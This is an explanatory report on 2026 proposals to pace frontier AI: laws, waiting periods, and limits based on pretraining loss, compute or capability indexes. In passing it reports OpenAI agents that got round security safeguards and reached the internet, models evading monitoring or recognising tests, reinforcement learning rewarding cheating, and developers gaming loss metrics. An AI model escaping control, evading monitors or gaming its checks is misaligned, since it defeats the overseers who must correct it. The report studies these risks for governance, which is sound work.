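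### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel to his September essay, and Altman and Brockman published their own proposal a few hours later. Both would make AI progress depend on safety, but Amodei wants Congress to impose the conditions, while Altman and Brockman want the laboratories to agree on them.

Amodei calls his version an early outline of legislation. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and, in Parekh's summary, rests on these principles:

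- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed outsiders test the models, and can block internal training as well as releases.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders work inside the companies, much as supervisors do inside banks.
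- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company must wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- **Pacing.** A company may not train or deploy a model past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have made matching gains.

Pacing in this sense is a legally imposed version of the full condition that Northgate adopted. The speed limit is simpler to apply, since a regulator can count days without judging whether safety has kept up. But like any rate limit, it does not ensure that the company uses the time well. Pacing is harder to specify, because somebody has to decide how much monitoring or alignment must improve to match a given gain in capability.

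In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a requirement to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggest measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman give people's control over their own future as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They want a limit even on well-behaved AI because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

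Amodei's thresholds would hold back a model whose safety had not kept up. Altman and Brockman would also hold back a perfectly aligned model if it were too far beyond human understanding. This is stricter than most company frameworks, which let a developer continue once its safeguards are good enough. The proposal is looser in other respects, because neither principle includes a number or specifies who decides when safeguards are sufficient. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to promise the same. A company can keep that promise for years without delaying anything, because it applies only once someone concludes that control is about to be lost.

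### What the companies have stopped

ABC News reported OpenAI's first pause on 18 August (*OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026), and Kahn reported the second on 26 September (*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). Amodei made Anthropic's delays public in his November essay.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | Why |
|---|---|---|
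| OpenAI, August | Some training | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most powerful models | An internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next models, for at least six weeks | To protect the models better against theft and improve their alignment |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Its classifiers against misuse need improvement |
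| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones, for 14 days | A first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement |

OpenAI paused because something had gone wrong, so its pauses are easy to justify, but they are little evidence of whether it would pause over a test result. They also show the problem with letting a company decide alone when to restart. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI improved its security, and on 9 September Lehane listed stronger isolation of research work among the added safeguards. About ten days later its agents escaped again, and Kahn reported that the improvements had proved insufficient. A restart condition like Northgate's, which requires outsiders to attack the new defences first, might have revealed the weakness before the agents found it.

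OpenAI has also made one lasting change that works like a condition. Its model Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before the company could use it more widely internally, and OpenAI monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning. However, this requirement delays a model only if the model fails the evaluation, which OpenAI runs itself.

Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining run without an incident to force it. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the run has moved from November to January, and will move again if the company is not satisfied with its progress by then. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; for a company three months ahead, it would be half the lead.

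The delay is loosely tied to better security and alignment, but Anthropic has published no numerical target and will judge the result itself. Delaying pretraining also doesn't stop reinforcement learning on its existing models, so those can keep improving during the six weeks.

The change in staffing may matter more in the long run, because it moves people from building models to the safety work that is supposed to catch up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now following. Parekh reports that Anthropic has also repaired over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems,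 using its models for much of the searching. That number measures effort, and it is hard to know what this means for safety without knowing how serious the flaws were or how many remain.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) also reports that Anthropic has postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. This goes further than delaying a release because it also keeps most of the company's own researchers from using the model.

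The evidence for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI consists of signatures and public statements. All three companies or their parents signed the Accord, Hassabis and Musk backed Amodei's first essay, and senior people at Meta and Google DeepMind signed the July statement. None of this shows that they have slowed a model's development, although a company can delay training without announcing it. Constantin notes that on 29 November, the day before Anthropic announced its waiting period, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini models.

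### How much a waiting period slows things down

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 60 days and normally uses each one immediately to help develop the next. With a 14-day wait, the model can help for 46 of the 60 days. With a 60-day wait, it cannot help with the next model, which is finished on the day the wait ends. With a 90-day wait, it first becomes available halfway through the development of the model after next.

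This reasoning, which makes the 14-day wait look weak and the 60-day wait look like a ban, leaves out the older models. During the wait, the newest model's predecessor still helps with research, so the delay depends on how much better the new model is at research. If research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, the work done during a wait of *w* days would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new model, so the wait delays the successor by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. Because the successor arrives later, the new model has some time left to help with it even after a 60-day wait.

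| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 5.5 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days |

If each model is only a little better at research than the last, Anthropic's wait delays the company by about a day per model. If each model doubles the speed of research, the delay is a week, and the wait Amodei recommends for law would make it a month or more. The rule has the most effect when AI is speeding up its own development fastest, which is desirable in a safety rule.

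A fixed wait would also matter more if models began to arrive every few weeks. With a two-week wait, only models at least two weeks old could work on capabilities. That supports Amodei's view that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on the next one immediately. The wait wouldn't stop acceleration, because the models coming out of it would keep getting better.

The real delay could be smaller than these figures. Chips and slow experiments also limit research, and a faster model does not help with either. A company may need two weeks to test a new model anyway, in which case the wait adds no delay. It is sensible that Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work during the 14 days, but some of that work may also make later models more capable. The wait covers only a model that "advances the frontier", and Anthropic decides which models do.

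### Too small, or binding only one company

Most of the criticism falls on Anthropic, perhaps because it has promised the most. On the day its shares began trading in November, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nolan reports that a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke there. Nolan also reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, some arguing that it has pushed the whole industry closer to self-improvement. Days before the protest, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

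The gap between 14 days and 60 is the easiest thing to criticize. A Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed it to pressure from investors and competition with rivals. Amodei replies that the wait is an experiment and may get longer. His September essay suggests another reason. He argued there that coordinated pacing would give developers time without weakening their commercial position, and a company waiting alone has no such protection. This is a fair reason for a gap, but it doesn't explain why 14 days is the right number, and Anthropic can end an experiment whenever it likes. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so the news did not put investors off.

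Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy of staying at the frontier and setting an example that competitors feel they have to match. He argues that a company at the front also draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence. If the standard at the "top" is still "woefully inadequate", as he thinks Anthropic's is, others gain little by copying it. He adds that a company in second place can also set an example.

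Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that being ahead does speed up the field, and that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is not leading, though less powerfully. His evidence that it works comes from recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. That may work for practices that require little sacrifice, but a delay requires a lot, and a rival that doesn't delay gains ground.

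Downes (2026) makes a different criticism of OpenAI. *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as Altman and Brockman's proposal, calls the proposal a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". The proposal's limits can move, as can Northgate's, but Northgate's moves only after its monitoring has passed a set test. The problem is that Altman and Brockman's principles name no such test, and until they do, a developer could raise a limit whenever it felt confident.

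Both companies answer that one developer cannot fix this alone. Lehane writes that technical work inside individual laboratories will not be enough, and Amodei considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both have acknowledged that slowing down would hurt them competitively. They could reduce that harm by slowing down together, but Amodei sees legal difficulties in doing so, and the June editorial saw it as a possible step towards a cartel. However, companies do not need permission to publish which test results would make them stop, or to let an outsider decide when they may start again.

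## Can a limit be set on pretraining loss?

Pretraining loss is a model's average error when it predicts text it has not seen. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this number, and eight days later Altman and Brockman suggested the same measure for their limits on superintelligence. Developers can measure loss during pretraining, so they could stop a run before the model passes a limit. But loss does not reflect what a model learns afterwards in reinforcement learning, which produced some of the largest recent gains. A limit on loss could be a useful part of a condition, but it would be weak on its own.

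### How to calculate loss and perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate the loss, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results over the whole text:

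L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. L is the cross-entropy loss, in nats. Perplexity is e^L, so the loss is also the log-perplexity.

Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Text so far | Correct next token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
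|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I really | like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The average of the last column is the loss, 2.07, and the perplexity is e^2.07, or about 7.9. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.10 would have a loss of 1.84 and a perplexity of 6.3.

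Code is more predictable than casual conversation, so losses on code are lower. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, and its figures from GPT-3.5 onwards come from internal code that it keeps out of training. If the test text were in the training data, a model could score well by memorising it.

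### Why better prediction tends to bring general ability

A model that predicts tokens well can also compress them well. A token that the model gives a probability of one quarter takes two bits to store, and one that it gives a probability of one half takes one bit. At GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 nats, a million tokens of OpenAI's code would compress to about 179 kilobytes, and at a loss of 0.76 nats, to about 137 kilobytes.

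To compress text that far, a model has to find the structure behind it. It can learn spelling and common phrases by counting, but it can better predict the last line of a calculation if it can do the calculation, and a correction to a program if it can see what was wrong. A large enough model with enough text tends to learn these skills because they are useful for prediction, even though pretraining never sets them as separate tasks.

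This also explains why small improvements in loss can matter, as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team argued in an interview summarised in Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. Most tokens are easy, such as the bracket that closes an expression, and models have long predicted them well. Suppose a new model raises the probability it gives the correct token from 5% to 37%, but only for one token in a hundred. The average loss falls by just 0.02. If those tokens require working something out, the new model may be able to do things the old one could not.

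The link between loss and ability is a tendency, though, and does not show which ability will appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted where on OpenAI's scale particular capabilities would fall (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

### What Pachocki proposed

Pachocki starts from the view that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in compression. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). His example is a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow, each with its own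 milestone.

He expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them yet. A model at about 0.76 had already begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He also expects that over that range, the main methods of checking alignment will work less well and models will more often recognise that they are being tested. So he wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and to have people look for flaws in the safety cases for them by the time anyone first uses such a model.

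Pachocki chose the window by extrapolating from recent progress. At a loss of 0.69, a model gives the correct token a probability of about one half on average, but nothing about that value makes a model dangerous. A cautious developer might set the first limit just above the window, at 0.71 or 0.72, but nobody has set one yet. When critics raised problems with the measure, several of its defenders, including Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, replied that this was not yet a specific proposal.

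Of the five parts of a complete condition, the proposal has most of a measure and an example of a milestone. It does not give a number for the limit, detail what must stop, or name a verifier. Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in December that "we must establish a stopping point", but The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI has named no outside verifier.

Loss has real advantages as the quantity to limit. It measures the result of research, so it works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research. It captures gains from better methods as well as from more chips. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks this makes it a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A test of a pretrained model's predictions also depends much less on skilful prompting than a test of whether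 it can, say, plan a cyberattack.

### How soon a limit would apply

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models along with the proposal. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these losses, leaving out one unreleased internal model. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

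The difference decides how soon a limit would hold anyone back:

| Fall in loss | Time at the old rate | Time at the new rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 below today's level | 4.5 years | 7.7 months |
| From 0.76 to 0.70 | 2.7 years | 4.6 months |
| From 0.76 to 0.68 | 3.6 years | 6.2 months |

Suppose developers set a limit 0.1 below today's level, and the monitoring work they need to finish before passing it takes a year. At the old rate, they would finish the work more than three years before any model reached the limit, so pretraining would not have to pause. At the new rate, pretraining would have to stop for about four months.

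A limit on loss applies at the same level whenever a model reaches it, so no one has to know which rate is right. But people need to know roughly how long they have to reach the milestone, and the estimates vary. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, in a later update, put the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. If the old rate was 0.022 a year, developers would have between five and a half and fourteen months before the loss fell by 0.1.

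The old rate is an average of very different periods, and the history looks more like a drop, a long flat stretch and another drop than like two steady trends. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 in 2022, and GPT-4 had reached about 0.91 by March 2023. Over the next two years, OpenAI's lowest loss was about 0.876, with GPT-4.5, and most of its models stayed close to 0.90. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, was hardly any better at prediction, and that steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3.

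### Is the acceleration real?

The philosopher Toby Ord, who studies AI at Oxford, suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits it has little held-out text. One possible cause is that the test consists of code. Developers have trained recent models more heavily on code, so the models might have improved more at predicting code than at everything else.

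Vladimir Ivanov, then a researcher at the organisation Aether, checked this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models whose weights anyone can download. The losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly changed when he switched between them. This makes the explanation less likely, although he could not test OpenAI's own models or its private code.

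Anthropic's curve, which its chief science officer Jared Kaplan published on 4 December, provides some independent support. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, which an error in OpenAI's test could not have caused. The change was less clear than OpenAI's, and METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

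That fits an explanation a LessWrong user gives in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). On this account, the fall was real, but OpenAI was catching up. After failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, it solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Greg Brockman had described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, in much the same terms. The user does not claim to be certain, but thinks any other explanation should have to be better than this one.

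If the steep fall came from catching up, 0.156 a year is a poor forecast, because a company can catch up only once. The average fall from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76 was between 0.05 and 0.06 a year, and at that rate a fall of 0.1 to the limit would take nearly two years. But according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki thinks a similar avalanche of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. The steep part of the curve covers less than a year, which is too short to tell a new trend from a one-time jump. Planning for the fast rate is safer when setting a limit, because if progress turns out to be slower, people will only have finished the safety work early.

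Capability indexes, which combine a model's results on many tests into one score, show no matching break in 2026. Three METR researchers suggested an explanation in a research note of 5 December. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly by making better use of long outputs while their loss was flat, for example to reason through a problem step by step. They may then have improved more through better prediction, so overall scores kept rising at a similar pace. METR labels such notes as unfinished work, but the explanation agrees with Pachocki's point that written reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

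### Why companies' scores cannot be compared directly

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code. If one company's code is more repetitive, its models will have lower loss even if they are no more capable. One can compare how fast the two loss curves fall, as METR did, but a shared limit of 0.70 would correspond to different levels of capability at the two companies.

They also use different tokenizers, the tools that divide text into tokens from a fixed list. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) puts GPT-3's list at about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4's at about 100,000. Shorter tokens are usually easier to predict. If a tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "choco" and "late", the second piece is almost certain once the model has seen the first, and this easy extra token lowers the average loss per token.

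Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are. He objects that a company acting in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why its rule needs adjusting.

The adjustment is simple. One divides the loss by the average number of bytes per token, a byte being the computer's unit of storage, roughly one letter of English. Dividing by ln 2 as well converts nats into bits:

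bits per byte = L / (bytes per token × ln 2)

Suppose Northgate and a rival, Eastmoor, test their models on the same text:

| Developer | Loss per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.289 |
| Eastmoor | 0.70 | 3.2 | 0.316 |

Eastmoor's model has the lower loss per token, but Northgate's predicts the text better, so a limit of 0.75 nats per token would stop the weaker model and allow the stronger one.

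The same problem can arise within one company. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that its curve may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, an equally good model would show a higher loss per token, so the flat stretch after GPT-4 could leave out some real progress. But a single change at GPT-4o could not explain the rapid fall in loss two years later.

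Measuring loss in bits per byte makes models with different tokenizers comparable, but developers would still need a common text that none of them had trained on and that stayed secret for as long as the limit depended on it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could make one fairly easily. Ivanov's study suggests they are right about the technical part, since he compared models from different developers on text newer than their training data. But he could run those models himself, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would have to let someone test their unreleased pretrained models or trust each other's results.

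Even with a perfect common test, nobody would know the lowest possible loss, which is one of four difficulties that Pachocki himself raises. Loss cannot fall to zero because some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer gives a variable. If the lowest possible loss on a test is 0.50, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 removes a third of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.60, the same fall removes half. Because the minimum is unknown, equal steps in loss may not be equal steps in ability, and in a series of limits spaced 0.05 apart, each could allow a larger gain in ability than the one before.

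### Gains that loss does not show

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes OpenAI's figures and calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He has three objections to using it as a limit. The best documented is that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. His examples, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), appear here beside the public index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*:

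| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Epoch AI's figures are close to Anthropic's, so the pattern does not depend on an index made by a company with a stake in the argument.

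If OpenAI had accepted a limit of 0.90 in early 2024, it could have built o1 and o3 but not GPT-4.5, which was weaker than either. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed over the next year, so one of the biggest accelerations of recent years would not have triggered a limit on loss.

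The table also gives some evidence that, among models with similar later training, the one with the lower loss is more capable. GPT-4.5 beats GPT-4o by about ten points, and OpenAI built neither as a reasoning model. The question is how much models would still improve if loss stopped falling.

Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to fit an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

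That is the best reply to Kaplan, because halving the speed would still give safety work a lot more time. But Ivanov is unsure that the result transfers to closed models. His models also come from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. If a limit prevented that, they would put more effort into everything else, and progress at a fixed loss would probably speed up.

### Gaming the number

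Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change its loss through how it trains the model or sets up the test. For example, a model given a whole file before predicting the next line will do better than one given only the previous few lines. A standard test could hold the test setup constant, but changes to the model itself are harder to rule out.

Ivanov and Larsen et al. both use the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, even though it might be brilliant at everything else. An auditor would notice that immediately, but there are subtler tricks. Suppose Northgate's model has a loss of 0.68 and the lowest loss allowed is 0.70. Northgate could add a final step that takes 2% of the probability away from the model's predictions and spreads it evenly over all possible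 tokens. This would raise the loss by about 0.02 without changing how the model ranks the tokens. Northgate could later remove the step to restore the original model.

Someone who could inspect the model would find that as well. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training programs and data, and to train the model further to bring out any ability the company has hidden. They worry more about cases where it is unclear what counts as cheating. For example, a company might train its model to predict several tokens at once because that works better, and its loss on ordinary prediction could worsen as a side effect.

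Davidmanheim answers the objection by saying he thinks a pretrained model's perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible measures, except by deliberately sabotaging the model. That seems fair. A developer can lower a score on a capability test just by prompting the model carelessly, which looks like an honest mistake. To raise the loss, it has to alter the model, the training or the test, which leaves evidence, though that evidence only helps if an outsider is allowed to look for it.

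### Pushing effort into reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". This is his most serious objection because it implies that a limit could do harm, whereas the other two imply only that it might achieve less than people hope.

A limit on pretraining loss could lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, because they would have chips available that they could no longer use for better pretraining. There is good reason to worry about this, since reinforcement learning can reward cheating that the grading software fails to catch, whereas pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, most of it written by people.

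Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. That system could then probably build more capable ones without breaking a limit on perplexity.

One reply is that models learn slowly from reinforcement learning. Ord calculates that each token in pretraining can give a model up to about 16 bits of information, while a pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit, even if the model wrote ten thousand tokens to get it. So companies could not simply replace lost pretraining with the same amount of reinforcement learning. But o3 shows that an inefficient method can still be powerful, since a little information about how to solve problems can be more useful than a lot of information about how people write.

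The better reply is to limit both pretraining loss and reinforcement learning. Kaplan's objection applies to a limit on loss alone, and Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Larsen and colleagues argue more generally that the proposal is incomplete but still worth adopting, because developers could add rules for later training once they had a working standard. The strength of that argument depends on how long the additions take. If a loss limit started next month and a matching limit on reinforcement learning arrived two years later, companies would have two years to do what Kaplan fears, so it would be safer to introduce the two together.

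### Progress that builds up behind the limit

Researchers at a company that has reached the limit can keep finding better ways to pretrain models, even though the company isn't yet allowed to use them. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks this makes limits on capability a bad way to pace development in general. For example, China might steal the accumulated methods, which would probably end the pacing abruptly.

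Suppose Northgate waits a year at a loss of 0.70 while its researchers find improvements that would lower it by another 0.05. If the limit then ends, its next model could go straight to 0.65, skipping the levels at which people had hoped to stop and evaluate. Pachocki's successive limits would partly prevent this, because Northgate would have to stop again at, say, 0.68. They would not help if someone stole the methods or if Northgate abandoned the agreement.

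Larsen and colleagues add that almost every way of slowing AI down lets some progress build up and arrive in a burst later. In their view, this makes a limit harmful only if the burst does more harm than the extra time does good. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods. That would fix the problem, but an outsider can check a model's loss far more easily than whether a researcher has thought of a better method.

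### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan wants to combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He offers to share data with OpenAI and other developers and raises the possibility of embedded evaluators. His reply partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint, made four days earlier, that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but had not named a concrete alternative to perplexity.

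Kaplan's proposal is closer to Pachocki's than their argument suggests, since both want more than one measure. Kaplan's measures are more clearly connected to the danger. A model that can get past its monitors is a problem whatever its loss, while a loss of 0.70 worries people only because of what they guess will come with it. But a developer can test how well a model evades monitoring only once the model exists and can act.

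Developers could combine a loss limit with Kaplan's tests. They could agree on a loss at which every pretraining run must pause, then give the unfinished model a short course of reinforcement learning and run the tests on the result. The run would continue only if the model stayed below the limits on those tests or the safety milestone had already been reached. The loss figure would then only determine when to pause and test, so it would matter much less that nobody knows exactly what a model at 0.70 can do.

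## What else could a limit be measured by?

A good measure for a limit would rise as models become more dangerous, and developers would know it early enough to stop a training run. Nobody could change it much without changing what the model can do, and outsiders could check it. Developers can easily track pretraining loss during a run, but it is less reliable as a sign of danger because it misses what models learn in reinforcement learning. The main alternatives are training compute, capability indexes, the length of the tasks a model can complete, and measures of how a company does its research, but each fails to meet at least one of these four criteria.

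### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A common estimate for pretraining is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × T

Here T is the number of tokens in the training text, and N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) that the model uses for each token. Each parameter needs about two operations per token to make a prediction and about four more to learn from the error. If Northgate trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, the run takes about 7.2 × 10^25 operations.

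That figure falls between two legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26. Developers that pass these thresholds take on extra duties but are not required to stop.

No other measure is available so early. Northgate can do this calculation before it switches on a chip, and so can a regulator who has seen its plans.

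Compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released this year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, some with far fewer. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), these include models that advanced the frontier, and McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. A law based only on the size of each training run would miss those gains.

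A commenter on backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the word "most" in the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. The figure does include reinforcement learning, though, so Anthropic has not simply left out the later stages of training.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than they do. The lower threshold would help for a while. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about two years, or in about one if AI doubles that pace.

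A threshold on single runs also misses most of a company's computing. A chip of the kind Nvidia introduced in 2022 might do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's total computing bill at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. Some of the rest serves customers, but experiments and the production of artificial training data also use a great deal of compute. A developer that wanted to stay under a threshold could put more compute into those two activities and keep the final run small.

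In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws relied on the assumption that stronger AI would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Pretraining has since picked up again, but mainly through better methods rather than bigger runs, so the warning still holds, though for a reason Caputo did not emphasise. Compute is still useful for deciding which developers a rule should cover, but much less useful for deciding when they should stop.

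### Capability indexes

A more direct approach is to test what models can do. Any single test is soon too easy, however, and different models have often taken different tests. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and intelligence tests, gets round this by placing models and tests on one scale:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

C is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

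The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, works this way. Its scale is fixed by two models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. With three invented tests, each with an a of 0.1, the formula gives these scores:

| Test | Difficulty | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 130 | 50% | 88% |
| Medium | 150 | 12% | 50% |
| Hard | 170 | 2% | 12% |

In practice nobody knows the capabilities or difficulties beforehand, so a program looks for the values that most closely reproduce all the known scores at once. A new model then does not have to take every test. If Northgate's model takes only the medium test and scores 73%, its capability is about 160, and it should score about 27% on the hard test.

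An index reflects reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so it would have shown the jump from GPT-4o to o3 that loss did not show. But the estimates are rough. Epoch AI put GPT-5.2 at 152 (confidence interval 149 to 157) and Gemini 3 Pro at 154 (152 to 158). Both best estimates fall under a limit of 155, but either model's true score could have been above it.

It is also unclear how much capability a point represents. *General capability*, an essay on how to measure AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same amount of "smarter" as the step from 85 to 100. The size of each step comes from the statistical model. This is a problem for a rate limit of, say, five points every six months, because five points may be a larger change at one level than at another. It matters less for a fixed limit, which only requires ranking the models correctly.

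An index can miss danger because it is an average, so a model could stay under a limit while being unusually good at cyberattacks. A high score also doesn't mean a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

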